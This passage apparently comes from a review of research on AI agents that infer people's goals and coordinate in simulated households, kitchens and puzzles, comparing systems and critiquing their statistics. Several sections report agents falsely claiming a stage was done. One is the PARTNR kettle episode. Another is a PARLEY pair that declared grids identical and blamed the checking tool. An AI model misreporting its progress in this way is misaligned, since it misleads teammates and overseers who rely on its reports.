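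CLIPS's success is therefore evidence for structured inference, but it is little evidence for prompting a language model to think about other minds. In CLIPS, a planner works out what each goal would require, Bayes' rule combines the evidence, and a small language model only judges sentences. GPT-4V, which had to do the whole job from one prompt, was worse at choosing the right help than the systems that followed instructions literally.

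Prompting may still work despite GPT-4V's failure, though. GPT-4V often misread the picture, inventing labels for objects or overlooking which gems were behind which doors. It reasoned more sensibly about the objects it identified. For example, it recognized that a red key opens a red door and that the door might lead to a gem. Tan and colleagues suggested that a language model might do much better with a text description of the grid.

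### Newer models on the same grids

Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) later tried this in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, giving GPT-4 text versions of 25 of the grids and 55 new instructions. With one prompt, they asked it to check whether each instruction was complete, true, relevant and unambiguous, following the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. GPT-4 chose 95% of the correct actions with this check and 75% without it.

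This task differed from CLIPS's because the correct response to an ambiguous instruction was to ask for clarification, whereas CLIPS had to resolve the ambiguity from the person's movements. Only five of the 55 instructions were incomplete requests that GPT-4 had to fill in. One author scored the answers. The version without the check was still meant to infer what the person wanted, so it wasn't a literal follower.

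*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) offers a closer test. Its agent, Tomcat, reads a text description of the grid, the person's movements and the instruction, then writes a plan for both players. The researchers adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids into 20 problems, eight with clear instructions and 12 with ambiguous or incomplete ones. One of Tomcat's two prompts contained two explained examples. The other contained seven examples of step-by-step reasoning, plus extra rules, including an instruction to infer which gem the person wanted. The researchers also tested 52 people, giving them about the same information as the first prompt.

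| | Goal correct, two examples | Goal correct, seven reasoning examples | Whole plan correct, two examples | Whole plan correct, seven reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – | 71% | – |

With enough guidance, GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (early 2025) did about as well as people, so a prompted model can make at least some of the inferences for which Tan and colleagues needed a planner. But the improvement from 50% to 85% is only seven problems out of 20. The longer prompt changed both the examples and the rules, so it isn't clear which helped.

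Saad and colleagues didn't run CLIPS or a literal follower on these problems. GPT-4o's 85% isn't comparable to CLIPS's 0.74, which is an average probability on a different set of problems. These studies therefore don't show whether a prompted model from 2025 or 2026 would beat CLIPS, or by how much it would beat literal following.

The newer models also read hidden meaning into clear instructions. Tomcat had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. The published rates imply that GPT-4o with two examples called all 20 unclear, including the eight clear ones. With seven examples, it still mislabeled five of the eight. Saad and colleagues think these errors made the two-example version perform worse. If so, a model that always looks for an unstated goal can do worse on simple requests.

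### When the words are enough

Following an instruction literally should work as well as inferring the goal when the instruction identifies one object and covers everything the person needs. In FISER's tests, an inference step didn't help GPT-4 with such requests. An agent that infers a goal anyway uses more computation and has another chance to make a mistake.

Following an instruction literally can work better than inferring the goal when the speaker doesn't leave things out in the way the agent expects. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested this with a block-building game called Build What I Mean. Two simulated speakers each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a color or a number of blocks. The natural guess is to copy the missing detail from the previous stack. If the builder has just stacked three green blocks and the speaker asks for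 "a yellow stack", the new stack should probably be three blocks high. This guess is always right for one speaker, Pia, but right for only four of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Lisa. The builder sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn the difference.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each built more than 95% of the fully specified structures correctly, regardless of who was speaking. The models could rely on the literal meaning of Lisa's words, but not on the inferences a listener would usually draw from them.

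In the interactive version, a correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. The answers are always right, so a builder that asks is sure of 5 points. Copying the previous stack earns 10 points with Pia but loses an average of 3.3 with Lisa. The best strategy is therefore to guess with Pia and ask Lisa. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

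| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% | 225 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% | 166 |

None of the three models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, and Gemini asked about nearly every gap, including Pia's, which were safe to fill. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but earned fewer points because it asked so many questions. In a separate experiment, the models rated their confidence without being able to ask questions. GPT-5.1's confidence in Lisa's incomplete instructions was 0.6 points lower than in Pia's on a four-point scale, the largest difference of the three. Its ratings reflected Lisa's lower reliability, even though it almost never asked her questions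 when it could.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) also gives a theoretical reason to be careful about reading too much into behavior. It considers a robot that learns what a person wants by watching them. A "literal" person simply pursues their objective, while a "pedagogic" person acts in a way meant to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan proved that, in their model, mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one always leads to worse results than the opposite mistake. This suggests that an agent should assume less when it is unsure how much a person is trying to communicate. The result isn't an argument for obeying words alone, because a robot that treats the person as literal still infers an objective.

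The benefit of inferring goals also depends heavily on how often people give unclear instructions. Suppose one request in ten is like those in the CLIPS problems, where literal following makes plans 1.5 times as long, and the other nine are clear. A literal follower's plans would then be only 5% longer than necessary on average. An agent that inferred goals might handle the unclear request perfectly but overinterpret some of the clear ones. It would lose its advantage once its plans for the clear requests were about 5.6% too long on average. If half of all requests were unclear, it would keep its advantage until those plans were 50% too long. None of these studies measured how often real requests are unclear.

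## Can an agent help by watching alone, with no instruction?

People often start a chore without saying what they are doing. A helper then has to infer their goal from their actions alone, as the movements-only version of CLIPS did, but it can revise its guess as it watches. Unrequested help can also create extra work. If the helper sets out forks while the person is trying to load the dishwasher, someone has to find the forks and carry them back.

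### The Online Watch-And-Help task

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this problem called Online Watch-And-Help. A helper shares a simulated apartment with a person, usually played by a planning program, who has a goal such as putting three plates, three forks and three wine glasses on the kitchen table. The helper sees the whole apartment and everything the person does, but it doesn't know which of 661 possible goals, across five types of chore, the person has. It may be unsure which objects the person needs, how many, or where they go.

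In the original Watch-And-Help challenge, from 2020, the helper first watched a complete recording of the task and then helped with the same task in a different apartment. The online version has no recording, so the helper has to guess the goal while there is still work left to do.

The main measure is speed-up:

speed-up = (steps the person needs alone / steps needed with the helper) − 1

If a chore takes 100 steps alone and 80 with help, the speed-up is 0.25, or 25%, although the time saved is only 20%. A helper that makes the chore take longer has a negative speed-up. The measure doesn't capture all the harm a wrong guess can do, because the episode ends as soon as the person's goal is met. Leaving a fork in the wrong room lowers the score only if it delays that goal.

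### When a guess is good enough to act on

NOPA, the helper that Puig and colleagues built, contains no language model. A neural network proposes 20 possible goals, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each. If the person's actions depart from the plan predicted for a goal, NOPA discards that goal. It draws 20 new goals when none are left or the 15 steps have passed. It estimates the probability that the person wants a particular result, such as a plate on the kitchen table, as the share of remaining goals that include it.

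The helper then scores each result it could bring about:

value = probability × steps saved − helper's steps − 5 × added disturbance

"Steps saved" is how many fewer steps the helper would need than the person, and "added disturbance" is how much further the apartment would be from its original state. Suppose the person would need 30 steps to get a plate to the table, the helper would need 10, and moving the plate adds one unit of disturbance. Leaving everything alone has a value of 0. If 16 of the 20 guesses include the plate, fetching it has a value of 0.8 × 20 − 10 − 5 = 1, so the helper fetches it. If only 8 include it, the value is 0.4 × 20 − 10 − 5 = −7, so the helper waits.

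The same formula can lead the helper to return an object it shouldn't have taken, because putting back an unneeded fork reduces the disturbance. When the helper knows which object the person needs but not where it goes, it can hand it to the person instead of choosing a table to put it on.

NOPA had a higher speed-up than every other helper that had to guess the goal, including one that always acted on the most likely goal. The helpers ranked in the same order when ten people played the role of the person being helped. A helper that knew the true goal reached a speed-up of 1.29, which is surprisingly high because two equally able workers who split a job evenly would reach only 1.

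Puig and colleagues also measured some of the disruption caused by wrong guesses. Without the disturbance term, the helper caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment and was slightly less useful. They don't say how many objects the helper left out of place in a typical episode, so it isn't clear how much the person would have had to tidy up.

### Training a language model without labelled goals

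NOPA's network learned from 6,000 episodes in which the program had access to the person's goal. Nobody keeps such records in a real home. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a small language model on people's actions alone.

The model reads a description of the scene and the person's actions so far, then writes several possible goals with a probability for each. A separate evaluator estimates how likely the actions would be under each goal and how plausible the goal was to begin with. In the gridworld tests the evaluator is a planner that treats all goals as equally plausible, and in the household tests it is Qwen3-235B, a large open language model. Training then makes the small model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward:

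reward = Σ q × log[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] − Σ q × log q

Here q is the probability the model gave to a goal. The last part is the entropy of the answer, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

Suppose the person has picked up two forks, and the model lists setting the table and loading the dishwasher as possible goals. The evaluator's two estimates multiply to 0.08 for the table and 0.02 for the dishwasher. If the model puts all its probability on the table, the reward is log 0.08, or −2.53. A 50–50 split gives the same reward. An 80–20 split, which matches Bayes' rule, gives −2.30, the highest reward possible with these two goals. By this standard, a good inference lists plausible goals that explain the actions and gives none of them more probability than the evidence supports.

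Without the plausibility estimate, a model could explain almost any action by inferring that the person wants to move every object in the apartment.

The method needs no labelled goals, but it relies on the planner or the large model for a theory of how people behave. If that theory is wrong, the small model will learn the same mistakes. The household prompt also lists the five types of chore, 11 kinds of object and five places to put them, so the model chooses from a large set of listed options rather than inferring arbitrary goals.

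### MindZero's accuracy and cost

Zhang, Lu and colleagues first tested the models with two-choice questions. In the gridworld, a person wants to put two of eight colored objects side by side, and the model must identify which two. The household questions concern what a person searching an apartment wants or believes. Two slower methods in the comparison add structure to an existing language model. AutoToM uses the model for Bayesian inference about mental states, and ThoughtTracing keeps several hypotheses and updates them. The computing figures are in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the small models have about 4 billion parameters.

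| Method | Gridworld accuracy | Gridworld computing | Household accuracy | Household computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 37.7% | 3.6 | 42.8% | 10.9 |
| Same model with ThoughtTracing | 50.3% | 31.0 | 54.5% | 291.2 |
| Same model with AutoToM | 49.3% | 344.4 | 54.7% | 177.5 |
| Same model with MindZero training | 95.0% | 3.6 | 72.7% | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 50.7% | – | 73.5% | – |
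| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7% | – | 60.8% | – |
| AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0% | – | 80.2% | – |

When all three methods used the same small model, MindZero was far more accurate than either structured method and needed much less computation to run. However, the paper's claim that it outperforms model-based methods in accuracy is too broad. On the household questions, AutoToM with Gemini 3 Flash beat every version of MindZero, the best of which scored 77.8%. In the gridworld, MindZero had also been trained on 2,400 questions from the program that generated the test, while the other models had no prior training on the task. The computing figures leave out training, which for the household tasks required running an evaluator with about 60 times as many parameters as the small model.

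### Does better inference speed up the work?

In the assistance tests, the model had to produce its own list of goals at every step, and a planner used the list to decide how to help. The household tests used Online Watch-And-Help with the helping planner from NOPA.

| Source of the goal guesses | Gridworld speed-up | Household speed-up | Household computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0% | −2.2% | – |
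| Small Qwen3 model, untrained | 1.4% | 2.3% | 213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1,102 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% | – |
| Small Qwen3 model with MindZero training | 23.0% | 19.1% | 201 |

Training turned a small model that barely helped into one that cut household tasks to about 84% of their usual length. Its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is much less certain, because the household test had only 16 episodes and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. The large models also had to answer without reasoning first, since a helper has to act in real time.

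In the gridworld, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash kept changing their guesses, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The comparison with MindZero wasn't quite even, though, because MindZero's instructions, unlike the untrained models', stated that the person always collects the nearer object first.

The small model helped much more when it kept several guesses about the collaborator's goal. The household speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when the model gave only its best guess, and to 5.2% when training gave no reward for entropy, which made the model overconfident.

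Zhang, Lu and colleagues left AutoToM and ThoughtTracing out of the assistance tests because both were too slow. They used NOPA's planner but didn't test its method of inferring goals, so the experiment can't show whether a trained language model helps more than the older combination of a neural network and inverse planning. NOPA's published scores can't be compared directly with MindZero's, because NOPA's helper could see the whole apartment and MindZero's could not.

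The study measures the harm from wrong guesses only as lost time, and even a helper with a random goal slowed the household tasks by just 2.2%. The study did not count the objects this helper left in the wrong place. The harm was clearer when 12 students took the person's role in four tasks. Help from the untrained small model slowed them down in two of the four, and in one of these they needed 58 steps instead of 47. With MindZero, they finished that task in 44 steps and were faster in all four tasks than without help.

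### Learning a household's routine

In Watch-And-Help, the helper carries nothing over from earlier chores, so it can do nothing useful until the person has begun. Someone who has lived in the house for a month might put the milk on the table before breakfast. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) built a robot agent that learns a household's habits from a record of moved objects, with entries such as "08:20, milk, fridge to table".

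The GAP system uses GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to divide each day's record into named activities. For each activity, ordinary code then builds a map of which moves tend to follow which, and when. During the day, the system keeps 1,000 weighted guesses about what the person is doing now, while a small neural network predicts the next activity and when it will start. A planner proposes moves, checks that it isn't too early for them, and favors those the person has accepted before. The robot waits before repeating a move the person has just rejected.

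The plain language-model baseline also uses GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt contains up to 14 days of records, the day's moves so far, and an instruction to list up to ten moves that would help right now. The comparison also includes SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, two earlier methods that predict moves directly from past routines.

The tests replay several weeks of activity in three simulated households, with two versions of the person. The scripted person follows the planned routine and never puts anything back just because the robot moved it. The adaptive person, played by GPT-4o-mini, can leave an object where the robot put it, return it, or take it to where it will be needed.

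Unlike the Watch-And-Help studies, this study counts the work that wrong guesses create. "Net moves saved" is the number of moves the robot spared the person minus the number the person had to make to undo the robot's work. "Disrupted moves" are planned moves that the person still had to make, but from an unexpected place. Both are percentages of the moves the person would have made alone.

| Method | Adaptive person: net saved | Adaptive person: disrupted | Scripted person: net saved | Scripted person: disrupted |
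|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Robot that knows the person's next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

On a day with 65 planned moves, −174.5% means about 113 extra moves. The plain language model looks useful with the scripted person largely because that person never tidies up after it. In that test, moving an object for no reason doesn't count against the robot unless the person needs the object later. With a person who puts things back, the robot can keep making the same mistake.

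Patel and Chernova conclude that a language model's general knowledge doesn't produce well-timed help without the rest of their system. That is true of the baseline they tested, but the baseline is weak because its prompt doesn't ask for the model's confidence or mark which moves the person has rejected. GAP uses both. Adding them to the prompt would show how much of GAP's advantage comes from its model of the routine and how much from deciding when not to act. A newer model might also do better, but the study didn't test one.

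With the adaptive person, GAP saved 17.7 moves per hundred and disrupted 11.7, so its help stops being worthwhile if each disruption adds more than about 1.5 moves of work for the person. Looking for a cereal bowl in the wrong cupboard could easily take that much effort. The study treats all ordinary moves as equal effort and doesn't estimate how much effort a disruption adds, so we can't tell from it how often this would happen.

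Anticipating an activity that hasn't started is riskier than helping with the current one. With the adaptive person, 62% of GAP's moves for the current activity were correct, compared with 53% of its moves for a later one. About a quarter of its moves were for later activities. A real person might be less patient than the simulated one if they found breakfast things set out on a day they had planned to skip breakfast.

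## When do messages between agents help, and when are there too many?

The helpers in Watch-And-Help had to infer a goal from what a person did. Two language-model agents sharing a chore can also tell each other what they have found and what they plan to do next. But talking takes time, and a message is wasted if the partner already knows the information or would have done the same thing without it.

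Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, built an early agent that has to make this trade-off. The agent, CoELA, runs on GPT-4 and has five modules:

- Perception finds objects in the camera image and builds a map.
- Memory stores the map, the progress of the task, what the agent knows about its partner, past actions and messages, and the code for each skill.
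- Communication has GPT-4 draft the most useful message it could send.
- Planning has GPT-4 choose between sending that draft and carrying out one of the available skills.
- Execution turns the chosen skill into single moves.

The researchers tested CoELA in two simulated settings. In Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH), two agents have 250 steps to finish a chore such as loading a dishwasher, and each message takes one step. In ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT), they have 3,000 frames to find scattered objects and carry them to one place, and can use bowls or baskets to carry more. Both agents know the goal from the start, but not where everything is, what their partner has found or where it will go next.

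The table compares CoELA with conventional planning programs without a language model. Agents in C-WAH get either a list of the objects in the room or camera images, depending on the version.

| Team | C-WAH steps, object lists | C-WAH steps, camera images | TDW-MAT objects delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner alone | 111 | 141 | 43% |
| Two planners | 75 | 103 | 61% |
| One planner and CoELA | 59 | 94 | 69% |
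| Two CoELAs | 57 | 92 | 71% |

Any second worker saves time, so the fairest comparison is between adding CoELA and adding a second planner. When given object lists, the team took 59 steps with CoELA and 75 with a second planner. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the CoELA scores come from a single run and C-WAH has only ten test chores.

Messages don't seem to explain much of it. The planner could probably make little use of CoELA's free-form sentences, yet replacing it with a second CoELA saved only two more steps. When Zhang, Du and colleagues stopped two CoELAs from communicating, they saw no significant drop in performance, although a small test could easily miss a modest one. Removing the memory module nearly doubled the number of steps. (Teams of a person and CoELA did get slower without messages.)

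According to the researchers, a useful message requires an accurate model of the partner, which GPT-4 often lacked. In one failure, Alice saw Bob holding a container and an object, concluded that he might not know how to use containers, and sent him instructions when he was already putting the object in the container.

### When is a message worth a step?

In C-WAH, a message is worth sending if it saves the team more than the one step it takes:

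expected gain = P(partner is about to waste effort) × P(message prevents it) × steps saved − 1

Suppose Alice has searched the bedroom and found nothing. Bob would need 12 steps to search it again. If there is a 30% chance that he is about to do so, and a 90% chance that a message would stop him, telling him gains 0.3 × 0.9 × 12 − 1 = 2.24 steps. (All the probabilities here are invented.)

If Alice has just seen Bob carrying plates towards the dishwasher, the chance that he will search the bedroom next might be only 5%. The expected gain from sending the message is 0.05 × 0.9 × 12 − 1 = −0.46, so she should keep working. Sending it is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 9%. To decide whether to speak, Alice therefore needs the same kind of estimate of Bob's intentions that she would need to plan around him without speaking.

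Repeating a message is rarely worthwhile. After Alice's first message, the chance that Bob will search the bedroom falls from 30% to 3%, so repeating it has an expected gain of 0.03 × 0.9 × 12 − 1 = −0.68.

Alice might also be wrong. If she overlooked a fork in the bedroom, a message that keeps Bob out of the room could waste, say, 20 steps. If her report is wrong with probability f, the expected gain from sending it is 0.27 × [12 × (1 − f) − 20 × f] − 1 steps, where 0.27 is the chance that the message changes what Bob does. Alice should therefore stay silent if f is above about 26%, or above 37.5% if messages took no steps to send.

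### Speaking only when plans might clash

CoELA leaves the decision to GPT-4's general judgment. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a more specific procedure. Its agent, CoBel-World, keeps two lists in a fixed notation, one of its own beliefs about the house, such as which room the apple is in, and one of what it thinks its partner believes.

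Before the task, the two agents agree on which kinds of belief to track. During the task, the language model updates both lists of beliefs and writes a plan for itself. It then takes the partner's point of view, using only what it thinks the partner knows, and writes three plans the partner might follow. Finally, it compares the plans and the lists to find conflicts, such as both agents planning to explore the living room, and important facts that only one agent has.

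If the model judges the problem serious, it writes a message with its own plan and the facts its partner lacks. Otherwise it acts without sending one. The model is prompted to tolerate small differences in what the agents know.

Wang and colleagues describe this as Bayesian-style reasoning, but the model judges in words whether a conflict is serious, without calculating probabilities or weighing a message against the steps it might save. The agent updates its list of the partner's beliefs only from messages, so when the agents exchange few messages, their lists can become outdated.

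The next table compares CoBel-World with CoELA and with CaPo, an agent that holds several rounds of discussion after certain events. All three use GPT-4o. Message length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Measure | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDW-MAT: objects delivered | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| TDW-MAT: message tokens | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |
| C-WAH, object lists: steps | 61 | 60 | 52 |
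| C-WAH, object lists: message tokens | 993 | 11,324 | 314 |
| C-WAH, camera images: steps | 99 | 99 | 71 |
| C-WAH, camera images: message tokens | 931 | 7,099 | 290 |

CoBel-World claims a 64–79% cut in communication, measured in tokens rather than messages, and a 4–28% improvement in efficiency over the strongest rival. The efficiency figure combines about 4 percentage points more objects delivered in TDW-MAT with 6–28% fewer steps in C-WAH. The advantage was smaller in some settings. For example, with the open model Qwen3-32B and camera images, CoBel-World needed 99 steps, while two conventional planners needed 102.

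By a rough estimate, sending fewer messages could explain most of CoBel-World's 8-step improvement over CoELA with object lists, but only about a fifth of its 28-step improvement with camera images. Better plans probably account for much of the rest. The estimate assumes that messages are about 60 tokens long, like the sample in CoBel-World's prompt. At that length, two CoELA agents would send about 16 messages per chore and two CoBel-World agents about five. Sending 11 fewer messages would save 11 steps, split between two agents, so the chore would be five or six steps shorter. CoELA also drafts messages it never sends, and if the token count includes those drafts, sending fewer messages explains even less of the improvement.

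With object lists, removing the belief updates and predictions raised CoBel-World's time from 52 steps to 68, which is worse than CoELA's. The agent uses them both to plan around its partner and to decide when to speak, so this result shows that they matter but not how much each use helps. Testing a version that keeps the predictions but lets the agent send messages at any time would separate the two uses.

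A team benefits even when only one of its agents tracks beliefs. In TDW-MAT, two CoELA agents delivered 63% of the objects. Replacing one of them with a CoBel-World agent, which tracks beliefs, raised this to 73%, and replacing both raised it to 80%.

Agents in CoBel-World still sometimes sent nonsensical messages or misread the ones they received. In one message, Bob announced a plan to put a loaf of bread into an orange. In another case, an agent read that its partner would continue exploring the office and then take objects to the bed, and recorded that the partner believed the bed was in the office.

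### Dialogue in the PARTNR benchmark

In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) found that messages can make a team less successful. They used PARTNR, a benchmark of household tasks such as putting a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then moving both to a shelf. A four-legged robot and a humanoid start in different rooms of a simulated house. Both receive the task instruction, but each keeps its own record of what it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or pour things, or switch appliances on or off.

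The researchers added a way for agents to send messages in ordinary language. In one version, sending a message uses a turn, while in the other an agent can attach a message to any action without using an extra turn. For each version, they used one prompt to limit agents to necessary messages and another to encourage them to speak. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. "Conflict" is the share of joint decisions in which both agents chose the same action on the same target.

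| Communication | Messages per episode | Conflict | Whole task completed | Average share of task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94% | 71% | 76% |
| Costs a turn, used sparingly | 3.8 | 2% | 53% | 72% |
| Costs a turn, encouraged | 4.2 | 0% | 47% | 62% |
| Free, used sparingly | 13.4 | 22% | 41% | 52% |
| Free, encouraged | 19.2 | 1% | 39% | 41% |

The silent agents almost always duplicated each other's choices but still completed the most tasks. Duplication doesn't lower their success rate much, because an episode allows 10,000 simulator steps. It can even help, since one agent may finish a job that the other has wrongly recorded as done.

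Agents that talked could lose the backup a second agent provides. In several episodes, one agent announced that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the task unfinished. This fits the scores of agents that were penalized for sending messages and sent few. They completed nearly as much of the average task as silent agents but finished the whole task much less often.

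A task with an electric kettle shows how a false report can spread when nothing discourages agents from sending messages. At the first step, the robot announced that it had moved the kettle to the entryway. The humanoid reported that it couldn't find the kettle, but then confirmed that the stage was complete. When the robot admitted that it hadn't found the kettle either, the humanoid told it that it was mistaken. The agents then skipped two more stages and eventually claimed to be putting the kettle on a dining chair. They completed none of the task, compared with 83% for silent agents.

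Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the lower success rate to the content of the messages. They counted the rooms, furniture and objects that agents mentioned by their simulator names and checked which agents had seen them. When messages cost a turn, 66% of the things mentioned were ones neither agent had seen, and just 12% were ones only the sender had seen. With free messages, the figures were 65% and 8%.

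However, the "unseen" count includes objects that agents didn't invent but plan to look for because the instruction names them. It also seems to contain errors. In the toy pineapple task, the robot reported putting the pineapple on a kitchen counter and told the humanoid to put the toy food next to it. If the report was true, the robot had seen the pineapple, the counter and the kitchen, so only the toy food could be unseen, but the count lists two of the four as unseen by either agent. Dialogue raised completion of that task from 33% to 100%.

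The paper's measure of shared beliefs has a related problem. When an agent mentions an object neither agent has seen, the measure adds it to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's, so their beliefs appear to diverge even if both are now thinking about the same object. Mentions of unseen objects are a plausible cause of the failures, and the kettle task is a clear example, but the measure can't show how often they caused one. A direct test would block mentions of anything the sender hasn't seen and check whether the success rate recovers.

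When messages didn't use up a turn, the agents also kept sending nearly identical status updates, and those updates became less likely to mention things the receiver hadn't seen. The agents mostly avoided this when each message used up a turn, which gave them a reason to be selective.

The drop in success varied between models. The table shows the change from silence to messages that cost a turn.

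| Model | Change in whole tasks completed | Change in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −18 points | −93 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −37 points | −60 points |
| Mistral Large | −5 points | −41 points |

The paper reports that all three drops in success are statistically significant at the 1% level. This can't be right for Mistral Large if the comparison used 80 episodes, as the paper says, because its 5-point drop would be a net loss of only four episodes. Sonnet's sample size is also unclear, because the paper gives it as both 80 and 100 episodes, and neither could produce the published success rates. All five rates would fit 51 episodes, which would make Sonnet's 18-point drop a loss of nine episodes. The finding that dialogue hurt Sonnet and Haiku is more believable than the exact figures. Newer models might be more careful about what they report.

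### When only one agent knows the recipe

PARTNR's agents could often succeed without talking because both had the instruction. *Collab-Overcooked*, a cooking benchmark by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), makes communication necessary by giving the recipe to only one cook and dividing the kitchen in two. Alice has the ingredients, the chopping board and the blender, Bob has the pot, the oven and the delivery point, and they can exchange items only over a shared counter.

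The benchmark scores an agent's ability to start a collaboration separately from its ability to respond. To start one, an agent must request specific actions, such as picking up an apple and putting it on the counter. The program compares the partner's actions so far with a correct sequence for the recipe and calculates

efficiency ≈ 1.9 × matching actions / (length of correct sequence + 0.9 × actions taken)

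A request counts as correct if carrying it out would raise this score. Suppose Alice should pick up an apple, put it on the board, cut it, pick it up again and place it on the counter. After the first two actions, her score is 3.8 / 6.8, or 0.56. Asking her to cut the apple would raise it to 5.7 / 7.7, or 0.74, so the request is correct. Asking her to get another apple would lower it to 3.8 / 7.7, or 0.49. The program scores responses the same way, using the actions the partner takes after a request.

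Sun and colleagues tested ten models from 2024, pairing agents that ran on the same model. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were worse at starting a collaboration than at responding. This makes sense because a request names the exact actions to take, so the responder can do well by following it literally. The requesting agent has to know which step comes next, what it can't do itself and what its partner can do.

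The scoring probably understates the difference. A response earns credit only if it advances the recipe, so an agent that faithfully carries out a bad request gets none.

The benchmark has 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many collaborative actions they require. GPT-4o completed 94% of the tasks at level 1, 68% at level 3 and 4% at level 6. DeepSeek-V3 completed 88%, 56% and 6% at the same levels. The reasoning model o1-mini completed 70% at level 1 but none at level 3. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level.

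To find out why performance fell, the researchers tested four models on five successive collaborative actions from level 3. The models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. They improved when the recipe was rewritten so that each line matched one action, but the decline remained. It mostly disappeared when the researchers moved a later action to the start of the recipe. The agents could therefore make the right request but had trouble keeping track of which request was due. Sending more messages wouldn't necessarily fix this, but a better record of progress might, as the belief-state prompt did in the bomb-disposal game.

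### Unverified claims and vague descriptions

In *PARLEY* (2026), Hernandez and Wilson tested GPT-4o with four puzzles that give two agents different information or abilities:

- In the tangram puzzle, one agent sees a sequence of four abstract shapes, and the other has to reproduce it from descriptions.
- In the grid puzzle, both agents see the current and target patterns, but one can place only X and the other only O.
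- In the scene puzzle, each agent sees a picture with two objects missing, and together they must find all four differences.
- In the map puzzle, one agent sees the obstacles and destination and guides the other, which can move but can't see the map.

Pairs of GPT-4o agents played each puzzle 100 times, with up to 30 turns per attempt. They solved 34% of the tangram puzzles, 73% of the grids, 80% of the scenes and 55% of the mazes. A separate GPT-4o judge then listed every problem it found in the conversations, and a clustering program sorted the 1,621 problems into six groups.

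| Problem | Share of all problems | Found in successful conversations | Found in failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified state, such as declaring success too soon | 34.7% | 89.3% | 70.3% |
| Vague, wordy or redundant messages | 17.4% | 42.1% | 62.7% |
| Failure to use feedback | 21.2% | 21.5% | 78.5% |

Planning and perception problems made up the remaining 26.7%. In one grid puzzle, the checking tool still reported a difference, but both agents declared the patterns identical and blamed the tool. In one scene puzzle, an agent described missing objects as "some items near the towel", which gave its partner little to look for.

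The judge also listed problems in successful conversations, so the first column doesn't show what caused pairs to fail. Failures to verify the state were the most common problem overall but appeared more often in successful conversations than in failed ones. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that successful pairs may have checked more often and so had more chances to make a recoverable mistake. After they accounted for the other problems and the type of puzzle, verification problems predicted failure, though less strongly than vague or redundant messages. Failure to use feedback was the strongest predictor. In a typical case, an agent resubmitted a sequence of shapes that the program had rejected.

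The judge and the players were all GPT-4o, so the judge may have missed mistakes that the model tends to make. The group of vague, wordy and redundant messages also mixes messages that say too little, such as an overly brief description of a shape, with messages that say too much by repeating information.

The researchers then added six instructions to both agents' prompts, including to question their assumptions, read all feedback, change strategy after two failures and describe things precisely. In 200 new conversations, the average success rate rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and successful conversations took about 11 turns with or without the instructions. The researchers added all six at once, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from clearer messages and how much from better use of feedback.

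## When do agents misjudge what a teammate wants?

Clearer messages and better goal inference can fix only some of a team's failures. Suppose Sam asks an agent for a plate, doesn't get one, and the team loses a soup. The agent may have thought Sam wanted an onion, much as GPT-4 fetched a radish in HandMeThat for someone who wasn't cooking. It may have understood the request but kept the plate. Or Sam may never have intended to serve the soup, and the agent's mistake was to rely on Sam.

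### Stopping the game to ask questions

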